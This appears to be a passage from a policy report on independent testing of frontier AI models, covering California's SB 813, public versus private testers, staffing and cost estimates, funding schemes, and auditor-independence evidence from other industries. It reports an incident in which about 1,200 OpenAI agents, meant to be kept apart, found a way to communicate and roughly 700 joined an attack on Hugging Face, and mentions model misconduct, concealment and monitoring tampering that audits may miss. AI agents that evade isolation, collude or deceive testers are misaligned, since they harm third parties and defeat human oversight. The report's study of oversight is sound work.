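The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, raised similar doubts about California's SB 813, which creates a voluntary scheme for private verifiers. In a letter on 25 August, BSA (2026) opposed the bill and called the scheme premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need outside checks or what an auditor should look for. It welcomed amendments from the day before, which had scrapped a planned state commission and made clear that audits were voluntary. Governor Newsom signed the bill a few weeks later.

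BSA also thought the bill's requirements for verifiers were too weak. The state had to consider whether applicants had enough technical expertise and could manage conflicts of interest. But the bill did not require a minimum level of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation from a recognised body or independent validation of the applicant's methods. A weak firm could therefore get a state designation that customers and courts would trust. BSA worried, too, that companies would feel they had to buy audits, since the bill made an audit relevant evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system.

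The complaint about qualifications is fair, but the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, points to its requirements on expertise and independence, and a state agency can still set strict qualifications. Andrew Freedman's argument against permanent rules is also a reason to leave the details to the agency. Requiring a track record could exclude good newcomers, because hardly anyone in the field has one.

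BSA's claim that the scheme is premature is weaker. The Illinois law and the White House accord will create demand for competent auditors whether or not California has settled what they should check. BSA would prefer companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own products, which would leave the checking with the developers. OpenAI, a BSA member, seems to disagree, since it welcomed the law after Newsom signed it.

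### When the government should do the testing

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for an answer in nine other systems of inspection and audit, including those for aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. They drew a three-step method from them:

1. Decide how critical the test is. It is more critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive or the company's claims are expensive to check. Critical tests call for a public body or experts it appoints.
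2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. This matters more when the test is less critical or when there are a great many tests to run, as with radio devices.
3. Choose the tester who best fits the answers.

For frontier AI, this means splitting the work. Government testers would run the test attacks that require access to a model's inner workings and concern dangers such as biological weapons. Private firms under public supervision would run standard benchmarks and audit AI companies' management and most of their security. The split is sensible because a leaked benchmark score does little damage, but a report on how to get weapons advice out of a model could be dangerous if it leaked.

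Stein and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the method is limited. They studied who does the checking in each industry, not how well it works. They count aviation as a case of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA relied on Boeing's staff and missed the danger of MCAS.

They also could not say in 2024 how critical AI is. They scored each industry from 1 to 3 on conditions such as uncertainty, potential harm and market concentration, then averaged the scores. Accounting averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while frontier AI could have been anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. The upper part of that range looks more plausible now that OpenAI rates one of its own models "Critical" for hacking.

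The small number of leading developers favors a government team over a competitive market of private testers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology (Khan, 2026), points out that governments usually bring in private assessors when they have too much to assess themselves, as the United States does for the cloud services that federal agencies use. That reason hardly applies to about five developers. Khan argues that government staff could start sooner, would be easier to keep independent because the companies would not be paying them, and would have better access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks.

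Counting developers understates the work, however, because one developer may release several models a year, and each may need several rounds of testing. Khan accepts that the amount of testing could grow as companies produce more versions and use more models internally, and thinks a mix of public and private assessors is reasonable.

A government tester can be independent of developers but not of politicians, as the White House showed in November when it sought informal reports from CAISSI's staff. Such a tester might be tougher on a company that has annoyed the president than on one that has pleased him. A law could reduce this risk by protecting the testers' jobs and making them record their findings before any political official sees them.

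### Whether governments have enough testers

Government testers can already do good work. Britain's AISI found misconduct by Astra that had not appeared in OpenAI's own test. But AISI ran out of time to finish its work on Astra, even though no law required it to examine every model.

Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU would need hundreds of people. They took the number of public staff who do such work in other industries and scaled it to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year:

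| Area of regulation | Public staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Company accounts | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

The results vary so widely that they are only a rough guide, and Stein and colleagues call the method simplistic. But adding up the people needed to examine each threat gives a similar answer. Stein and colleagues assume that one threat could take up to a dozen people. At that rate, covering Amodei's four dangers would take up to 48 people for each model, or 240 if five developers each had a model ready at the same time.

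Employing those 240 people at $400,000 each a year, including overheads, would take $96 million of the $100 million a year that the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised for the American centre. Khan expects the main constraints to be the cost of scarce experts and of secure, classified computers, because running tests takes much less computing power than training a model. Special hiring rules could help the centre recruit quickly but would not close the gap with industry pay. Many recruits would come from the developers and might hope to return, so Khan wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

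The rules for missed deadlines may matter as much as the number of testers. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would require a government evaluation before release, but developers could release the model without penalty if the government missed its deadline. Khan objects that this would make the check weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. That would give developers a date to plan around without letting a model through because of a staff shortage.

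### What more time and access would reveal

Even a skilled and independent tester will miss things without enough time and access. The four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose show how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of a model, see its reasoning and switch off filters | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Already happening |
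| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' inner workings, internal records, interviews across the company | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
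| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment soon. Auditors can make a different kind of statement at each level. At level 1, they might report that in three weeks they found no sign that a model could reliably help with new cyberattacks. At level 3, they might confirm that the company has not secretly carried out a training run above an agreed size.

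Brundage and colleagues emphasise access to the whole company because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the danger. A company's main product may have good safeguards while its staff use a riskier version internally. The company may also loosen a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit. Auditors at level 2 would check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and at level 3 they would monitor continuously for changes.

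Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, much less time than a typical level 1 audit takes. A law that required outside testing without specifying how much time and access testers must get could lead to many more assessments like that one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Level 3 comes close to putting evaluators inside the company, which the SAFE AI Act and California's proposed Assure Act would do. Evaluators present during training can ask for a test before the company has fixed a launch date.

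Working on site also helps with security. Brundage and colleagues suggest locked-down devices and separate teams that each see only part of the company's secrets, as already happens in corporate mergers. Evaluators also need to hide their tests from the developer, which could otherwise learn to pass them. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure hardware that hides each side's material from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

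Placing evaluators inside a company is not enough. Boeing's authorised representatives also worked inside the company, but they depended on it for their pay and careers. For level 3, Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, and a separate oversight body to receive the full reports. Regularly rotating evaluators between companies would also make it harder for them to grow too close to the staff, though each new team would need time to learn how its company works.

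Brundage and colleagues favour a private profession of auditors, partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments being skilled and fast enough. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. The government would approve its standards. But they think level 4 would probably need government involvement, for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information.

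Since skilled government testers are scarce, a regulator could begin with a small permanent team at each of the five or so leading developers and bring in private specialists for particular tests. The regulator would choose the specialists, and the team at each developer would make sure they got the right version of the model and enough time with it. Government experts with security clearances would still run the tests that depend on classified knowledge of weapons.

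## What does testing cost, and who should bear it?

Permanent testing teams and outside specialists need steady funding. Their work costs little compared with what the leading developers spend on computing, but the same bill could ruin a small company. How a law divides the cost therefore matters more than the total.

### METR's $400,000 inquiry

One of the few public figures for the cost of outside scrutiny comes from METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI had set many copies of its models, known as agents, to work on hacking exercises. It had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of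 agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a developer's models through its programming interface.

They needed so much computing because they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to go through, and used AI for much of the reading. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. The AI was OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI was the subject of the inquiry, its funder and the maker of its main tool.

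The $400,000 leaves out the investigators' pay, which OpenAI did not cover. It is also an imperfect guide to the cost of testing before release, because METR had to reconstruct several days of unplanned activity. Still, it suggests that the largest developers can easily afford outside scrutiny. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $400,000 every five minutes.

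### What a test costs

Automated tests usually cost less than METR's inquiry, because the tester mainly pays for the model's output. The prices below come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's website, and three research papers: *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), *AutoformBench* (2026) and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, is a public comparison of AI agents.

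| Test | What the money bought | Approximate cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight HAL tests | One agent (median) | $800 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| PaperBench: reproduce 20 machine-learning papers | One agent | $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| 77 computing tasks of up to three hours each | Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 | $285 | Li and colleagues |
| The same 77 tasks | GPT-6 Astra | $30,600 | Li and colleagues |
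| Nine HAL tests | Nine models, once each | $40,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| The same nine tests | Nine models, eight times each | $320,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| 341 tasks in advanced mathematics | Nine models | $125,600 | *AutoformBench* |

Repeating tests is expensive but hard to avoid, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Cutting tests short saves money but misses some abilities. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the third hour accounted for 51% of spending and only 21% of successes. A company choosing a model for its office might skip that hour, but a regulator looking for dangerous abilities should not, because those abilities may only show up in the late successes.

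Human participants make testing more expensive. In RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, experts made 71 attempts at tasks with an eight-hour limit, to allow comparison with models. If each attempt took the full eight hours and experts earned $150 an hour, their time alone would cost about $85,000. A study of whether AI helps beginners in a real biology laboratory would also need bench space, materials and safety supervision.

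Developers rarely publish their contracts with testers, so estimates of what a full audit costs are mostly guesswork. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. That is far below the $96 million a year needed to employ 240 government testers, but those testers would cover several dangers at five companies, while Cottier was estimating the cost of evaluating abilities.

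Delay can cost a developer more than the test itself. If a new model would add $1 billion a year to profits, each day of delay would put about $2.7 million at stake, and a 13-day delay like GPT-5.6's about $36 million, though some of that money would only arrive later. Delay also hurts customers, including security teams that want to use the model to find flaws in their own software. But a test delays a release only if it takes longer than the developer's other preparations. SecureBio worked on GPT-6.2 Astra for 18 days and still finished four days before launch.

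### Why testing may get dearer while AI gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

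Falling prices help someone who wants to repeat an old result, but a regulator has to test the newest model, whatever it costs to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that a fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run because they were larger and did more reasoning. The total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose.

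Longer tasks raise costs further. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 39.4 million tokens on each task set by Li and colleagues. That cost about $397 per task, or roughly $10 per million tokens. At that price, one attempt at a billion-token task would cost about $10,000, and eight attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost about $4 million. Discounts for text that a model has already processed would reduce the bill, perhaps by a lot.

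A tester with a small budget may therefore report that a model is safer than it is. When AISI raised the limit on hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, its estimate of how long a task the leading models could handle rose from about two hours to 14. At Astra's price, the higher limit raises the cost of an attempt from $25 to $500. A developer that pays the tester directly has a reason to prefer the cheaper test, so a test rule should set a minimum computing budget no matter who pays.

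Some testing costs could be cut without weakening the tests. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same benchmark on the same model because they publish a single score instead of the full record. A regulator could require testers to share detailed results with other approved testers, who could then spend their money on new questions.

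### The case for charging developers, and the case for public money

Developers create the risk by building and releasing a model, and they keep the profits. If taxpayers pay for the tests, people who never use AI subsidise some of the world's richest companies. Developers also influence how much a test costs. Testers will need less time at a company that keeps orderly records and gives them prompt access, so charging by the hour gives developers a reason to do both.

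The argument for public money is strongest for research into new tests. Once someone has worked out how to measure how much a model helps with biological weapons, every developer and regulator can use the method, so no single company has a reason to pay for everyone else's benefit. Public money also keeps testers independent of the companies they judge, though politicians can cut the testers' budget after an unwelcome finding or fail to pass a budget at all.

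A sensible law would divide the costs by purpose. Developers would pay to have their own models tested, while the public would pay for basic research, classified work on weapons and checks on whether the testing system is working.

Developers may pass part of the cost of testing on to customers. If they passed on all of a levy of 0.12% of revenue, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 2.4 cents. A flat fee for each release is harder to pass on because it doesn't increase the cost of serving another customer, and a company whose rivals pay proportionately less can't raise its prices without losing business. Funding testing through taxes would avoid raising prices, but many customers would still pay for it as taxpayers.

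### Ways of getting the money to the testers

The simplest arrangement is direct hire, in which the developer chooses the tester and pays it under contract, as the White House accord will presumably require. This is quick and costs the government almost nothing, but the tester has to please the developer to get next year's contract.

Free credits provide computing rather than cash, and they can be generous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes how attackers used METR's stolen access for three weeks, at the expense of a developer that had provided it free. Credits probably cost a developer less than their list price, but they do not pay salaries, and the developer can stop supplying them. Money alone would not have replaced them in the Hugging Face inquiry, because METR also needed unusually high usage limits from OpenAI. A law could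 make computing part of the access that developers owe to testers, and let the regulator decide how much is enough.

With a fee per model, the developer pays the regulator, which then does the testing or hires someone else to do it. A company that releases six models pays more than one that releases two, so the regulator's income rises with its workload. The fee also gives developers a reason to describe a new model as a minor update to avoid paying it.

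A levy takes a share of each developer's revenue, regardless of how many models it releases. This suits a permanent testing team, whose salaries must be paid even when there is little to test. But revenue is a poor measure of risk, and revenue from AI is hard to calculate for a company like Google, which builds AI into products that people also buy for other reasons. The law would need to define which income counts.

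Public appropriations, the money Congress votes for an agency, can pay for work that benefits everyone. But Congress can authorise spending, as the draft Great American AI Act would have done for CAISI, without ever providing the money.

If developers were liable for the harm their models did, insurers could demand a test before offering cover and charge more for a worrying result. Insurers would have good reason to want an honest test, because they would have to pay for accidents. But they have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to set a price, and the damage from an engineered pandemic could bankrupt both the insurer and the developer. Insurance is better suited to frequent, limited losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

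Philanthropy can fund independent groups before any government is ready to act. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its inquiry, so other funders had to pay its staff. Donors can move quickly and back unpopular work. But they can also lose interest, so it would be odd to make a compulsory test depend on their gifts.

### What drug companies and nuclear plants pay

American regulators already use several of these channels together. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* lists the FDA's charges for the fiscal year beginning in October 2026. A new drug application costs $4,600,753 if it requires clinical data and $2,300,376 if it does not. Companies also pay an annual "program" fee of $416,857 on approved drugs.

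By law, annual program fees supply 80% of the FDA's revenue from drug fees, and the large fee for each application supplies the other 20%, according to an FDA notice in the Federal Register. The FDA's income therefore stays fairly steady when companies submit fewer drugs than expected. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the current law runs until September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The FDA commits to review deadlines in return for the money, so each renewal gives drug companies a chance to bargain over how quickly it reviews drugs.

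The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors, charges by the hour. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the standard rate at $337, calculated by dividing $788.9 million in staff, support and overhead costs by about 2.34 million hours of direct work. The rate rose from $318 even though those costs had fallen, because the agency had lost staff and had fewer hours to spread the costs over. An AI regulator that set its fees this way would have the same problem if its testers left for industry.

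At $337 an hour, ten people working full time on a model for 20 business days would cost about $540,000, not including computing costs. Developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154, which leaves out most of the overhead. At that rate, the same AI test would cost the developer about $246,000, and taxpayers would cover the difference.

Hourly charges make the bill hard to predict and give the regulator little reason to hurry. The NRC has introduced fixed caps on some fees, under a 2025 executive order from Trump. A cap would reassure a small AI developer, but a regulator that reached the cap before finishing a difficult test would need other money to complete it.

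Even at the NRC, hourly and other service fees raise only $188.2 million, or 23% of what the agency expects to collect from industry, while annual fees raise $630.6 million. Congress has also exempted some work from cost recovery, including university research and general homeland security, which resembles the division between developers and taxpayers suggested above. Both agencies' experience suggests that annual charges would be a better main source of income than release fees.

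### Dividing a $120 million bill

Suppose an American testing programme costs $120 million a year. That would pay for the 240 staff and leave $24 million for computing, secure buildings and outside specialists. Suppose also that developers release 12 frontier models a year and together earn $100 billion in revenue. The table compares a small developer and a large one, each with one release that year.

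| How the programme raises $120 million | Developer with $50 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fee for each release | $10 million (20% of revenue) | $10 million (0.02%) |
| Levy on revenue | $60,000 (0.12%) | $60 million (0.12%) |
| One-fifth from release fees, the rest from a levy | About $2.05 million (4.1%) | $50 million (0.1%) |

An equal fee takes 1,000 times as large a share of the small firm's revenue as of the large firm's. The levy takes the same share from both, but it charges the large firm $60 million for a single test. The large firm might reasonably object that it is paying for its competitors' tests. However, its models probably reach far more people, and it benefits if a rival's disaster does not bring down the whole industry.

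The mixed scheme copies the FDA's 20% share for applications. It gives every developer some reason to economise on testers' time, though 4.1% of revenue is a heavy charge for a small company. The FDA deals with this by charging according to size. RAPS lists the annual fee for makers of generic drugs as $1,927,291 for a large firm, $770,916 for a medium one and $192,729 for a small one. A similar scale for AI would cost little if most of the money came from a levy. Excusing ten companies with $50 million in revenue from the full levy would cost $600,000, or 0.5% of the budget.

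The number of payers is a greater worry than the size of the budget. If five developers shared the $120 million equally, each would owe $24 million. If one closed or moved abroad, the other four would each owe $30 million. A reserve fund or some public money would reduce that increase.

### Would compulsory testing protect the largest companies?

Testing has many fixed costs, which favour big companies. A new developer has to prepare documents, learn the regulator's methods and keep staff free to answer questions, however few customers it has. It may also wait longer for a tester if established companies have already booked the good ones. A large developer that helped to write the standards will understand them from the start. Smaller competitors therefore have reason to be suspicious when the biggest companies ask for regulation.

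Size thresholds partly address this complaint. California's stricter duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $10 million fee would be 2% of that. A company in the "large" tier of the FRONTIER Act's July text would have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Spending another $10 million a year on tests would raise that total by no more than 3%. The cost of chips is a far bigger barrier to newcomers at the frontier than a test at this price.

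But a company might hold down its revenue to stay below a threshold, and thresholds can leave a dangerous model untested because its developer is small. A better rule would require tests based on what a model can do and charge developers based on what they can afford. The NRC already separates the two questions to some extent. Small firms still need its licences, but it excused them from an estimated $10.4 million in fees for 2026.

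A discount on testing fees does less to solve the problem of delay. A large company can earn money from its existing products while it waits for a result, but a start-up may have only one model and enough cash for a few months. A guaranteed place in the queue could help the start-up more than a lower fee.

### The harder case of open-weight models

Open-weight developers publish the files that contain a trained model, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Many earn little from the model itself, so a flat release fee burdens them most, and a levy on revenue may collect almost nothing from them.

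Open-weight models can also need more testing. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so a tester has to find out how easily they could do this and how the model then behaves. The developer cannot recall the files if a fault turns up later. Computing is the cheaper part of the job. Li and colleagues report that the tasks that cost about $30,600 to run on GPT-6 Astra cost about $2,500 on the open-weight model Kimi K3. But the experts who try to break the safeguards cost the same whether or not the developer has any income.

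Open models bring benefits, so a regulator should hesitate to impose testing costs that would drive them off the market. Gundlach and colleagues compared models by cost and score on GPQA Diamond in November 2025 and found that open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices. Losing them could cost customers far more than a testing levy would. But a public subsidy for every open release would help pay to publish models that nobody can withdraw.

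The fairest approach is to base discounts on the developer's means, regardless of how it distributes the model. A company as large as Tencent can pay to test its open-weight models, but a university may not be able to. The NRC's rules offer a precedent by exempting non-profit educational institutions from fees that would have come to about $13.7 million in 2026. People who make small changes to an open model should not have to pay for a complete new test each time, unless a change adds a dangerous ability.

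An American regulator would also struggle to collect a fee from a Chinese company that gives its model away and has no American sales. If only American developers paid, the law would put them at a disadvantage without keeping the foreign model out. One solution is to extend the fee to cloud companies that earn money by running open models for American customers. The fee would still not apply to people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

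## Do testers report honestly when the tested company pays them?

Developers can be charged for testing without being allowed to choose the testers. If a company both chooses and pays its tester, the tester can lose business by reporting bad news. It can avoid that without falsifying anything, by stopping after the easy tests, accepting the company's explanation for an odd result or wording a serious finding gently, perhaps without realising it. Evidence from other industries suggests that testers in this position often report too favourably, and that better rules can change this.

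### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many factories there with high potential to pollute have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test whether different rules would produce more honest reports.

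The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and it could lose that certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while auditing a typical textile plant should have cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

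The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
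3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

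The colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, where false reporting was routine. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

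Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the factories under the new rules. The improvement in reporting therefore did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution.

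The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because most of the pollution cuts came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a factory was slightly over. An honest AI tester will likewise have little effect on developers if nobody acts on its findings.

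The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the factories got them as a package. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, and the pollution that auditors reported rose at that point by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that a recent re-check made auditors more accurate at other factories. No similar evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or the central pool.

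Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher pay and still invent their readings. If auditors were not assigned to companies, those known for leniency would still win customers. A legislator who copied only the central pool might not get the same result.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package's costs were $1,300 per factory and its benefits $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually start to collude.

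### Bond ratings before and after the payer changed

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P) both used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, as Jiang and colleagues explain, Moody's began to charge the companies that issued the bonds instead. S&P made the same change in 1974, so for about four years the two agencies were rating the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

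*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the bonds cannot easily explain the result. S&P raised its ratings only on bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality, where it had more reason to please the issuer.

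Higher ratings could still be accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) compared companies' ratings with their later defaults. Companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often. This ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it.

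The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the system, concluding that ratings paid for by issuers are more informative and less biased than those paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too generous. Likewise, an AI tester could rank five models correctly by risk but wrongly call the riskiest one safe enough to release.

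The think tank's doubts about the alternatives are better supported. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but need a good rating to get around rules on how much capital they must hold. Customers who paid for AI tests might also want a favourable result if they had already built their business on the model.

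### Company auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting and other work. Andersen could therefore have lost far more than the audit fee by upsetting Enron's managers.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of the company's board, rather than its managers, now hires the auditor. The act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and the partner in charge must hand over to a colleague after five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes one of its top finance executives, the audit firm must wait a year before auditing that company again. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can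 fine them or stop them from auditing listed companies.

The audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress left this requirement out.

The clearest evidence that the reforms helped comes from inspections. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those in countries that let PCAOB inspectors in with those in countries that kept them out. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The threat of inspection seems to improve audits even when the client pays.

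But it has not solved the problem. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Many of these audits were chosen because they looked risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Weak evidence also does not mean that a company's accounts were false. Congress introduced most of the reforms at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the consulting ban or the rotation of partners contributed.

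### The PIP breast implants

EU law required the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have a private certifier approve its quality controls, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German company. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had PIP implants.

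TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, and there is no proof that it was lenient with PIP to keep its fees. The more obvious fault was that PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and controlled what they saw. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products themselves, though they had to investigate if they saw signs of a problem. A new EU law that year required a surprise audit at least once every five years.

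AI testers are often in a similar position to PIP's certifier. They examine the version of a model that the developer gives them, on dates agreed in advance. A surprise check that customers are using the same version would be much cheaper than a factory visit.

### Reputation and liability

Defenders of private testing reasonably argue that a tester known for false reports has nothing to sell. A developer that hires METR gets credibility as well as technical help, because outsiders are more likely to believe METR than the developer. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They think reputation works best in markets with a few large audit firms, but add that American experience shows the need for a regulator even there. The Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms,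 but only after Enron's shareholders had lost their money.

Concern for reputation also keeps testers honest only if people find out about their mistakes. People often discover a bad financial audit when the audited company goes bankrupt, but an AI tester that misses a dangerous ability may keep its good reputation for years, until someone uses that ability.

Legal liability has similar limits. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud was discovered. AI testers are also too small to pay for a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20 in January 2026. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that was merely careless would face little risk from lawsuits. Stricter liability would make testers more careful, but it might drive the small ones out of business.

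### Why AI testers are unusually exposed

Brundage and colleagues report that rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. AI testers may find such limits hard to meet because there are very few leading developers. A tester with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and would need at least seven to meet a 15% limit or ten to meet a 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that testers could take on other kinds of work.

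People also move between testing organisations and developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, only a few hundred people worked full-time at specialist organisations that test frontier models for safety. A tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Many experts also own shares in developers, and while a company is private, its former staff may not be able to sell their shares quickly.

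Evidence from credit ratings suggests that a rating agency can favour companies its shareholders have invested in. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied two investment companies that together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. Moody's rated companies more favourably than S&P did when those two shareholders had important investments in them. An AI tester should therefore disclose who owns it as well as what its staff own.

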